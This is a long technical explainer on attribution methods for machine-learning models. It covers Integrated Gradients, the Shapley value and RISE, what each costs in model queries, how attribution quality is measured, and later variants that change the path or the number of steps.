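# Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP and RISE: how they work, what they cost in model queries, and how learned explainers compare

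## What attribution methods compute and what counts as a query

An attribution method explains a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for how much it contributed to that prediction. The attribution is the full set of scores. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls this a local explanation because it concerns a single prediction, whereas a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

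Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP and RISE are local, per-input methods. They need no prior training, but they run the model tens to thousands of times for each input, so the total computation grows with every input explained. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of faster alternatives, reports that SHAP, another per-input method, takes about 27 seconds for one image of 32 × 32 pixels. A learned explainer is a separate neural network that outputs the attribution in a single pass, after a training phase that accounts for most of the computation.

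### One image and its gradient

Each class has its own attribution, so the same pixels can score high for one class and low for another. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on a photograph of several sheep, and it detected both sheep and a cow. The attribution for "cow" gave high scores to the one black sheep, while the evidence for "sheep" came from the white ones. Petsiuk et al. suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

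The cheapest way to get such scores is to take the gradient of the class score at the image itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier whose score for a class is linear in the pixels:

S(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image written as a list of pixel values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it, whose weights are the derivatives of S with respect to the pixels at I₀. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative changes the class score a lot. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels, which gives one score per pixel.

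One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give all these derivatives together. The resulting maps are crude but useful. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge and reached a 46.4% error without training on any object locations, against 29.9% for the winner, which did train on them. The linear approximation holds only for small changes to the image. Removing the black sheep is a large change, so the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the classifier's new output. Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP and RISE examine larger changes by running the model on altered versions of the input, which requires more model runs.

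### Levels of access

Attribution methods differ in how much access to the model they need, which determines where they can be used. With black-box access, a user can only send inputs and see outputs, as is usual for customers who reach a company's model over the internet. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) contrasts this with white-box access, which opens up the weights, activations and gradients. Some white-box attribution methods need only the gradients of the output with respect to the input, while others need the full internals and some knowledge of how the network is built. Grad-CAM, for instance, combines the feature maps of a convolutional network, and AttnLRP works through the attention layers of a transformer.

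RISE needs only the model's outputs, including a numerical score for the class in question, so it works on a closed model. Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP need gradients, which a closed model doesn't provide. A user could in principle estimate a gradient from outputs alone by slightly changing one input value at a time, but each change requires another run of the model, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values.

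The term "model-agnostic" blurs this difference. In the auditing literature, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses it narrowly, counting black-box audits as model-agnostic because they do not touch the model's inner workings at all. *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) uses it for any method that makes few or no assumptions about the architecture, which includes both RISE and Integrated Gradients. That paper's overview of capabilities marks GradSHAP as not model-agnostic, but its text and results put GradSHAP in the model-agnostic group. The second classification makes more sense, because GradSHAP requires no more of the architecture than Integrated Gradients does. Below, "model-agnostic" means not tied to one architecture, so a model-agnostic method may still need gradients.

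### What a query costs

A query is one evaluation of the explained model on one altered input, such as a masked or faded copy of the image. The query budget, K, is the number of queries a method uses to explain one input. It is usually called the number of steps in Integrated Gradients, samples in GradSHAP and masks in RISE. A RISE query is only a forward pass, while Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP also compute a gradient, so each of their queries takes more compute.

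The reason is that software computes gradients by reverse-mode automatic differentiation, of which backpropagation is a special case. This method runs the function forwards, recording the intermediate values, then applies the chain rule to each operation backwards from the output to the inputs. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the gradient of a single output takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as much. In the survey's timing test on a physics formula with 50 variables, computing the gradient this way took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the function, while estimating it by changing the variables slightly took 28.63 times as long.

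The estimate can be more precise for neural networks. In training, a backward pass computes gradients for each layer's input and weights. For convolutional networks, *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020) estimates that the two together take about twice the computation of a forward pass. Attribution needs only the input gradients. For transformers, the operation counts in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) put these at slightly more computation than one forward pass. A gradient query also requires an initial forward pass, so it should take a little over two forward passes' worth of computation in total, as long as the software skips the weight gradients.

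A backward pass also increases memory use. A forward pass alone can discard a layer's values as soon as the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs many of them again, so the software has to store them. In the worst case, this storage grows in proportion to the number of operations in the model.

Most of the queries for one explanation are independent, so a graphics processor can process many of them in one batch. Batching shortens the wait as long as the processor has spare capacity, but it does not reduce the total work. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for the VGG16 classifier and 8,000 for ResNet50. In batches of 100, the 4,000 masks take 40 rounds, but the model still processes 4,000 images. Larger batches also use more memory.

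So two methods with the same K can take different amounts of time and memory. Pan and colleagues gave RISE, Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP 100 queries each per image and timed 1,000 explanations of an image transformer on one machine. RISE took 260 seconds and used 15.9 gigabytes of memory, Integrated Gradients took 312 seconds and used 24.5 gigabytes, and GradSHAP took 313 seconds and used 7.1 gigabytes. The times differ much less than the operation counts would suggest, perhaps because part of the time went to work outside the model, such as preparing the altered images. GradSHAP used less than half the memory of RISE even though it computes gradients, probably because the programs held different numbers of copies in memory at once. K is a fair count of model queries, but a comparison of the resources each method uses should also include measured time and memory.

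### The Shapley value

Several of the methods described below approximate the Shapley value or borrow from it. The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In attribution, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. Applying the rule requires a value function v, where v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present.

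Suppose a classifier sees an image with two regions, a head and a fleece, and its probability for "sheep" is as follows:

| Regions present | Probability of "sheep" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Head only | 0.4 |
| Fleece only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the head is added first, it contributes 0.3 and the fleece then contributes 0.5. If the fleece is added first, it contributes 0.2 and the head then contributes 0.6. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders, here 0.45 for the head and 0.35 for the fleece. These sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Using only one order would be unfair, because the two regions together add 0.3 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the region added second would get credit for all of that extra 0.3.

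For d features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The attraction of the formula is that no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, among them that the scores add up to the total change and that a feature with no influence gets zero.

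The number of sets makes exact computation hard. Each feature is either present or absent, so d features make 2^d sets, and without further knowledge of the model, each set needs its own evaluation of v. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses a census table with 12 features, which make a manageable 4,096 sets. It also divides images into a grid of 14 × 14 patches, and these 196 patches make about 10^59 sets. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes shortcuts for linear, tree-based and deep models. These estimators exploit the model's structure, each under its own assumptions.

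The general solution is to draw random orders, add the features one by one in each order, record what each feature contributes, and average over the orders. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this estimate is right on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many orders, and with 196 patches a single order requires nearly 200 evaluations of v.

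All of this assumes that a feature can be absent, but most models cannot accept an input with missing features. Covert and colleagues list several ways to handle this from the literature, including replacing the missing features with a neutral value such as zero, drawing their values from other data, and using a separate model for each set of features. The choice changes v and therefore the Shapley values. Drawing values from other data also requires more model queries, because each evaluation of v averages over several of them.

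Many papers call the fixed replacement values a "baseline", and they often use the same word for an existing method that they measure a new one against. Jethani and colleagues use it both ways within a few paragraphs. Here, "reference input" means the input that stands for an absent signal, such as a black image, and "comparison method" means an existing method in a comparison.

### Measures of quality

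For a small table, researchers can compute Shapley values almost exactly and check an attribution against them. They can't do this for images, so they use indirect tests. Some tests remove or add parts of the image in order of their attribution scores, record how the model's output changes, and report the area under the resulting curve (AUC). Others compare the attribution with what people have marked in the image.

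| Measure | Procedure | Good score |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the highest-scored pixels first; area under the class probability | Low |
| Insertion | Add the highest-scored pixels first; area under the class probability | High |
| Exclusion AUC | Remove the highest-scored patches first; area under the accuracy | Low |
| Inclusion AUC | Add the highest-scored patches first; area under the accuracy | High |
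| Positive AUC | Mask the most important features first; area under the accuracy | Low |
| Negative AUC | Mask the least important features first; area under the accuracy | High |
| Pointing game | Share of cases in which the top-scored pixel lies inside the marked object | High |
| Segmentation overlap | Agreement between high scores and the labelled outline of the object | High |

In the deletion test, if the probability of "sheep" starts at 0.9 and falls in a straight line to zero by the time a tenth of the pixels have been removed, the area under the probability curve is 0.045. If it falls evenly until the last pixel is removed, the area is 0.45. In the first case, the pixels that the attribution ranked highest are ones the classifier depends on.

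Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed deletion and insertion in this form, set removed pixels to a constant value. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image and sharpen it region by region, because pasting pixels onto a blank canvas can create false evidence. For example, the classifier may classify an oval patch on plain grey as a balloon.

Exclusion and inclusion AUC modify deletion and insertion in two ways. Jethani and colleagues record how often the top class still matches the original model's top class, rather than tracking a probability. They also take the predictions from a second network, which they trained to imitate the original model on images with missing parts. Deletion scores and exclusion AUCs are therefore not on the same scale, even for the same image and attribution.

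Positive and negative AUC are named for the order in which features are masked, and a lower positive AUC is better. Pan and colleagues take both tests from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) and compute them from classification accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) still uses both tests and interprets high and low values the same way. Like the other area measures, they depend only on the ranking of the features, so errors in the size of the attribution scores don't affect them as long as the order is right.

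The pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box that a person drew around the object. Segmentation labels trace the object's outline and allow finer tests. Pan and colleagues use 4,276 labelled images and report three measures. Pixel accuracy is the share of the most important patches that lie on the object. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the overlap between the object and all features with above-average scores, divided by the area the two cover together. Mean average precision (mAP) is the area under the precision-recall curve when the scores are used to predict where the object is. All four measures favour explanations that highlight the object, even where the classifier relied on the background.

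## Integrated Gradients: adding up gradients along a path

The gradient at an image describes only small changes to it, and it can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged:

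f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises in step with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. If the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 between them, and x must account for the whole rise because it is the only feature. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero, and an attribution based on that gradient would also be zero.

Image classifiers' outputs flatten out, or saturate, in much the same way. In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) gradually brightened a photograph from black and tracked the probability that the classifier InceptionV3 assigned to its class. The probability was already 0.83 at a quarter of full brightness and 0.89 at full brightness. Nearly all of the change happened among dark copies of the image, so the gradient at the original image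 does not reflect it.

### The path integral

Integrated Gradients therefore collects gradients all the way from the reference input x′ to the input x. It follows a straight line between them. At a fraction α of the way, the altered input is x′ + α(x − x′), which for a black reference image is simply the original at a fraction α of its brightness. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

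where F is the model's output for the class in question. The integral is the average gradient of feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. The feature travels a distance of 2, which makes the attribution 1, exactly the rise in the output.

The match is no accident. Write g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output along the line. By the chain rule,

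g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the attributions. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), so

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness. If the network's output for the reference input is close to zero, as it usually is for any given class when the reference is a black image, the scores add up to roughly the prediction itself. Sundararajan and colleagues used this to break down the output of a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs together contributed −3%.

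The proof requires the gradient to exist at almost every point of the line. Networks built from ReLUs have creases where it doesn't exist, but a line normally crosses a crease at a single point, which has no effect on the integral. A line can also run along a crease, however. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with the reference input (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The two features are equal all along this line, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it and the attribution is undefined.

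### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at the formula by way of axioms, because they distrusted experiments as a guide. If the output falls after someone removes the highest-scored pixels, the attribution may be good, or the network may simply have never seen such a mutilated image before. They could not think of an empirical test that separated a bad attribution from a misbehaving model or from unnatural test images. So they listed properties that any attribution should have:

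| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the reference input differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score |
| Dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions |
| Linearity | The attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their attributions |
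| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output from reference input to input |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features get equal scores if their values are equal in the input and equal in the reference input |

The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the ReLU example shows. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because it satisfies completeness. If the input and baseline differ in only one feature, every other feature scores zero because its distance from the baseline is zero, so the remaining feature gets the entire change in the output.

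Implementation invariance rules out some of the rivals. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also avoid saturation by comparing the input with a reference or by using large steps, but they pass these differences backwards layer by layer. The chain rule holds for gradients and in general fails for finite differences, so the result depends on how the network splits up its computation. The 2017 paper demonstrates this with two small networks:

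ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks have the same output for every input, but DeepLIFT and LRP give them different attributions at (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference input. Integrated Gradients gives both networks 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. The output stays at zero for the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), and on the second half the gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The negative score means that x₂ lowered the output. Similarly, in a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the edges of lesions got positive scores and their interiors got negative ones.

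Any smooth path from x′ to x yields attributions that satisfy every axiom in the table except possibly symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy those other axioms, and that only the straight line also preserves symmetry. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, later papers found counterexamples to both claims. The problem is partly that the theorems came from economics, where the functions are better behaved than neural networks.

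Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fixed the result by adding conditions. One of these, non-decreasing positivity, forbids negative scores when no move from the reference input towards the input can lower the output. The only methods that satisfy it along with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages over paths on which each feature moves only towards its value in the input. Among single paths of this kind, only the straight line satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance, which means that changing a feature's units doesn't change its score. Integrated Gradients is therefore unique only if one accepts these further conditions and considers only single paths, which excludes the Shapley value because it averages over many.

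### Aumann-Shapley cost sharing

Integrated Gradients uses the same formula as the Aumann-Shapley rule, published in 1974, which economists use to divide the cost of a shared facility among customers when that cost depends on how much each one demands. The rule scales all demands up from zero together and finds the average marginal cost of a unit of each customer's demand along the way. It then charges each customer that average multiplied by the number of units they demand. In Integrated Gradients, the features take the place of demands, the model's output takes the place of cost, and the reference input is zero.

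The ordinary Shapley value instead adds the customers one at a time, each with their full demand, so its paths follow the edges of a box, while Integrated Gradients follows the box's diagonal.

Integrated Gradients can give the same attributions as Shapley values. In the sheep example, suppose the classifier's probability is 0.1 + 0.3h + 0.2w + 0.3hw, where h (head) and w (fleece) run from 0 (region absent) to 1 (region present). This formula reproduces the four probabilities given earlier. Along the diagonal, where h = w = α, the gradient for the head is 0.3 + 0.3α, which averages 0.45, and the gradient for the fleece is 0.2 + 0.3α, which averages 0.35. These averages equal the Shapley values of the two regions.

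Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give different attributions for min(x₁, x₂), an example that Sundararajan and colleagues use, with (0, 0) as the reference input and (1, 3) as the input. Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always smaller, so the output equals x₁. The gradient is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and Integrated Gradients gives the whole change of 1 to x₁. The Shapley value is calculated by changing one feature at a time, and the output stays at 0 until both have changed. The feature changed second gets the full 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½.

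| Rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The symmetry axiom doesn't determine which attribution is better, because the two features have different values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice somewhat subjective. One argument for Integrated Gradients is that x₁ is the bottleneck in the input (1, 3), so raising x₂ further wouldn't change the output. One argument for the Shapley value is that it splits the credit evenly at both (1, 1.001) and (1.001, 1), while Integrated Gradients gives everything to x₁ at the first point and everything to x₂ at the second.

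A clearer advantage of the straight line is that it needs fewer model evaluations. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, following the edges in even a single order takes 10,000. Following the edges also produces patchwork images, half photograph and half black, that may be unlike anything in the training data. The straight line produces dimmed photographs, which are closer to the images InceptionV3 was trained on, since their brightness was randomly changed.

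### From the integral to m gradient queries

For an ordinary network nobody can solve the integral with pen and paper, so the method replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Each term is one query with a gradient, so the query budget K equals m, however many pixels the image has.

The ReLU example shows how the sum approaches the true value of 1. The points lie at 2/m, 4/m and so on up to 2, and only those below 1 have a nonzero gradient. Counting the derivative at the kink itself as 0 gives:

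| Steps (m) | Points with gradient 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 22 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.98 |

The error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps, but it is larger with 22 steps than with 21 because a sampled point lands exactly on the kink.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions to within 5% of the change in output. They advise developers to check this and to increase the number of steps, m, if the sum is too far off. The check requires only one extra forward pass, for the reference input, because the last point on the line is the input itself and its output is already available.

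### Words and embeddings

There is nothing halfway between two words, so the straight-line path can't run through text directly. It can instead run through embeddings, the lists of numbers into which language networks first turn each word or piece of a word. Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros as the reference input. This vector doesn't correspond to any word, but training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a natural limit for a word that carries no information. Adding up the scores for all the numbers in a word's embedding gives one score per word without changing the total across the input.

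One test applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The attributions showed that the network used "how many" as evidence for a numeric answer, as expected. They also showed that it wrongly used the name "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question.

Their other text model was a translation system based on LSTMs, a recurrent design that was standard before transformers. It needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they explained by the network being highly non-linear. Translation also takes more computation because each output word has its own attribution. The words can share forward passes, but each needs its own backward pass at every step, so a ten-word translation at 300 steps takes 3,000 backward passes.

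### How many steps are enough

Later measurements on image classifiers show that the number of steps needed depends on the model and on the test. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, ran Integrated Gradients on AlexNet, an early image classifier, doubling the number of steps from 1 up to 256. They compared every score with the result at 300 steps and judged 128 steps sufficient. On InceptionV3, Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, still found an average error of 6.6% at 128 steps, over the 5% limit. Swain and Singhi measured how far the sum of the attributions was from the change in output, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, the 128-step figure comes from AlexNet and should be tested on other networks before it is used for them.

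Many papers use a round number of steps. Bhat and Raychowdhury put the usual range at 200 to 1,000 and estimate that an explanation takes 50 to 1,000 times as long as the prediction. *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026), which includes vision transformers, uses 200 steps and cites the 2017 paper for that choice. The 2017 paper tested no transformers, which did not yet exist for images, so using 200 steps is a convention. Anyone explaining a transformer has good reason to check the sum on their own inputs.

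Integrated Gradients' extra queries gave better results than the plain gradient in two tests by Hesse and colleagues. The first test replaced pixels with a blurred copy of the image, starting with those that had the lowest attributions, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's score before it was converted to a probability. Higher is better. On AlexNet, Integrated Gradients with 128 steps reached 7.57, while the plain gradient, at 3.62, did no better than random attributions, at 3.68. The second test removed the pixels with the largest attributions first, whether positive or negative, and tracked accuracy, so lower is better. Integrated Gradients scored 11.12, the plain gradient 11.82 and random attributions 14.10. One query was therefore enough to find pixels that mattered, but not to determine whether they counted for or against the class.

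### What the completeness gap measures

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the computed attributions and the actual change in output. To see what it measures, add the approximate scores over all features. By the chain rule used in the proof, the terms at each point combine into the slope of the output along the line:

Σᵢ IGᵢ ≈ (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ g′(k/m)

The right-hand side is the m-step approximation of the integral of g′. The exact integral is F(x) − F(x′), so the gap is the error in a single integral, the one for the summed scores, and comes entirely from using a finite number of steps. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*.

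An attribution consists of many integrals, though, one for each feature, and their errors can have opposite signs. Consider the function

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂² + x₂

from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output rises by 1. The exact attribution is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With five steps, the sum gives 1.2 for x₁ and −0.2 for x₂. The total is 1, so the gap is zero, yet both scores are off by 0.2, and a feature with no net contribution appears to count against the prediction. The reason is that the slopes of the two features change by equal and opposite amounts along the line, so the output itself rises at a constant rate.

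The absolute value of a sum of errors is at most the sum of their absolute values, so Swain and Singhi describe the gap as a lower bound on the true error. A large gap proves that the scores are inaccurate, but inaccurate scores can also produce a small gap if their errors offset each other, especially for an image with 150,528 values. Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the scores one by one with those from a 300-step run. Their method takes much more computation, because every image needs the 300-step run as well.

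### Spacing the steps unevenly

Even spacing wastes queries on parts of the line where the model's probability barely changes. For InceptionV3 and a black reference image, most of the change happens near the dark end. Bhat and Raychowdhury redistribute the steps for each image. They first divide the line into a few equal intervals and run the model at the boundaries, without computing gradients, to measure how much the probability changes in each interval. They then allocate the gradient steps in proportion to the square root of that change and space them evenly within each interval.

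Suppose there are 100 steps and four intervals, which account for 81%, 9%, 9% and 1% of the change. Allocating steps in direct proportion to the change would give the last interval only one step. Allocating them in proportion to the square root of the change gives the intervals 56, 19, 19 and 6 steps. Bhat and Raychowdhury introduced the square root because direct proportion had given too few steps to intervals with little change. The problem returns if there are too many intervals, and the gap began to grow again beyond eight.

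At an equal completeness gap, their method was 2.6 to 3.6 times faster than even spacing on InceptionV3. The speedup was largest at the strictest limit on the gap, 0.005 in units of probability. The first stage took 0.2% to 3.2% of the total time. The paper does not compare the scores of individual pixels, so the two methods could still differ in the accuracy of those scores even when their gaps are equal.

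RiemannOpt, the method of Swain and Singhi, chooses the points once for each model and then uses them for every image. It runs Integrated Gradients with 128 steps on 200 images and records how quickly the gradients change at each position on the line. It then looks for the positions that minimise an upper limit on the error:

½ × Σ |h′(αⱼ)| × (αⱼ₊₁ − αⱼ)²

Here h′ is the rate at which the gradient terms change, averaged over features and images. The formula penalises long steps, particularly where the gradients change quickly. For InceptionV3, this happens around α = 0.1, where the object first becomes visible to the network. Individual images gave similar positions, which justifies using the same positions for all images.

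The average gap, as a share of the change in output, was as follows on roughly 40,000 ImageNet images:

| Method | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| With RiemannOpt | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| With RiemannOpt | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |

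Swain and Singhi claim up to a fourfold reduction in steps. That figure applies to Blur Integrated Gradients, a variant whose path starts from a blurred image and sharpens it. There, 16 well-placed steps are as good as 64 evenly spaced ones. For ordinary Integrated Gradients the reduction is less than twofold, and at 128 steps it nearly disappears.

This is hard to reconcile with the other result, in which uneven spacing helped most when the accuracy requirement was strictest. Fitting the steps to each image may explain some of the difference. The two papers also define the gap differently, one as an absolute amount and the other as a proportion. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) also fitted the steps to each image, but reported only a minor effect on ordinary Integrated Gradients. Of the three papers, only Bhat and Raychowdhury's supports a saving of twofold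 or more on ordinary Integrated Gradients.

### Networks for which the sum is exact

For some networks, a few queries are enough to compute the integral exactly. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear piece. ExactLine, a method that Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2019, uses this to compute the exact integral. It needs a gradient for each piece along the path, and Swain and Singhi put the number at about 14,000 per image for large models. The method also can't handle attention or the normalisation layers in transformers, which are not piecewise linear.

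Hesse and colleagues get by with a single gradient, at the price of changing the network. They remove the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. With ReLU activations and ordinary pooling, scaling the input then scales the output by the same factor:

F(αx) = αF(x) for α ≥ 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. It is the same all the way from zero to the input, so its average is just its value at the end, and

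IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

Without its constants, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) could not plateau away from zero.

Hesse and colleagues retrained three classifiers without biases. The share of ImageNet images for which the right class was among the top five guesses fell by 0.7 percentage points for AlexNet, 0.2 for VGG16 and 1.4 for ResNet-50. On the retrained networks, the one-gradient formula differed from a numerical run of Integrated Gradients by an average of at most 1.2%. On the original networks, it was off by 79% to 98%, so it can't replace the numerical run for a model with biases. The formula also requires the reference input to be zero and F to be the score before the softmax function turns it into a probability. The method suits a team that is about to train a network and will need many attributions, for instance to guide the training.

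Feng and colleagues took a related approach in July 2026 for graph neural networks, which work on structures such as molecules. They replace the activation function with z + θz², where θ is learned, and replace the normalisation with plain scaling, so the output is a polynomial in the input features. Each block can double the polynomial's degree, so L blocks give a degree of at most 2ᴸ, and the gradient along the line has degree at most 2ᴸ − 1.

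Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a classical technique, uses this. It places m points at chosen, unevenly spaced positions, weights each one, and integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. L blocks therefore need 2ᴸ⁻¹ gradient queries. For the function x₁² − x₂² + x₂ above, whose gradients are linear, the midpoint alone gives the correct scores of 1 and 0.

Feng and colleagues used four blocks and eight points, and the completeness gap fell to the level of rounding error. Here the small gap is also evidence that each feature's attribution is accurate, because the rule is exact for each feature. The polynomial networks' accuracy was within one percentage point of a conventional network's on all five datasets, and slightly higher on one. Some of them took much longer to train, with 800 passes through the data instead of 100 in one case and 9,000 instead of 4,000 in another. The query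 count also doubles with every block, so a network of ten blocks would need 512 points, more than most people use for the ordinary approximation. The method doesn't allow attention, softmax or ReLUs, so it can't be applied to today's language models.

### Paths that change the attribution

Uneven spacing and exact formulas are ways to compute the integral that Sundararajan and colleagues defined. Other methods change the path or the weights along it, so they would give different scores from Integrated Gradients even with unlimited queries. If one of them needs fewer steps, that doesn't mean Integrated Gradients itself can be computed in fewer steps.

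They usually aim to reduce noise. Once the classifier's output has mostly stopped changing, the gradients on the rest of the line add little to the total but can still scatter positive and negative scores over the background. Guided Integrated Gradients, from 2021, is designed to avoid this by moving the features with the smallest gradients first. Each step depends on the one before, so the software can't batch them. Swain and Singhi also found a completeness gap of 61% even at 128 steps.

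Walker and colleagues' Integrated Decision Gradients keeps the straight line but multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output at that point, so stretches where the output is flat contribute nothing. The method needs far fewer steps if the points cluster where the output changes, and 50 such points gave maps as good as 600 evenly spaced ones. Because of the weighting, the scores add up to the integral of the squared slope, which in general differs from the change in output. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from 0 to 2, the total is 2 although the output rises by 1. Walker and colleagues claim that their method shares the axiomatic properties of Integrated Gradients, including completeness, but the formula they print does not satisfy completeness. They also give 2 as the ordinary Integrated Gradients score in this example, where the correct value is 1.

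The flat stretches may deserve some weight. Henry and colleagues tested this on one image, using a path they designed. They revealed the image's pixels in order of score and measured the area under the classifier's confidence curve. The area was 0.92 for scores from the steep part of the path, 0.69 for scores from the flat part and 0.42 for a random order.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) objects to the use of a straight-line path. One example is a photograph of black jets, explained against a black image. The jets' pixels are the same in both, so the distance xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero and Integrated Gradients gives them a score of zero. In a second example, a small network separates two crescents of points on a plane. The network is equally confident about most points in a crescent, yet Integrated Gradients gives some of them a large positive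 score for one coordinate and a large negative score for the other. The scores still add up to the correct total, so a completeness check would not detect the problem. Unlike numerical cancellation, this cancellation would remain even with more steps.

Geodesic Integrated Gradients looks for a path that avoids steep regions as far as possible. For small inputs, it links sampled points into a network and searches for the route that best avoids steep regions. With ten steps for each link and five neighbours for each point, this takes as many gradients as Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, plus the search. For images, it optimises a path for every input, with settings that need tuning.

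Salek and Enguehard also propose a new axiom, under which the absolute values of the scores must add up to the absolute change in output. They state that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is such a geodesic. This can't be true in general, as the linear function F = x₁ − x₂ shows. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so with (0, 0) as the reference input and (3, 1) as the input, every path gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −1. The absolute values add up to 4, but the output rises by only 2. The axiom would in effect forbid features from counting against a prediction, even when they do. The jets are a better reason to use a new path than the axiom is, though a different reference input would also help with them.

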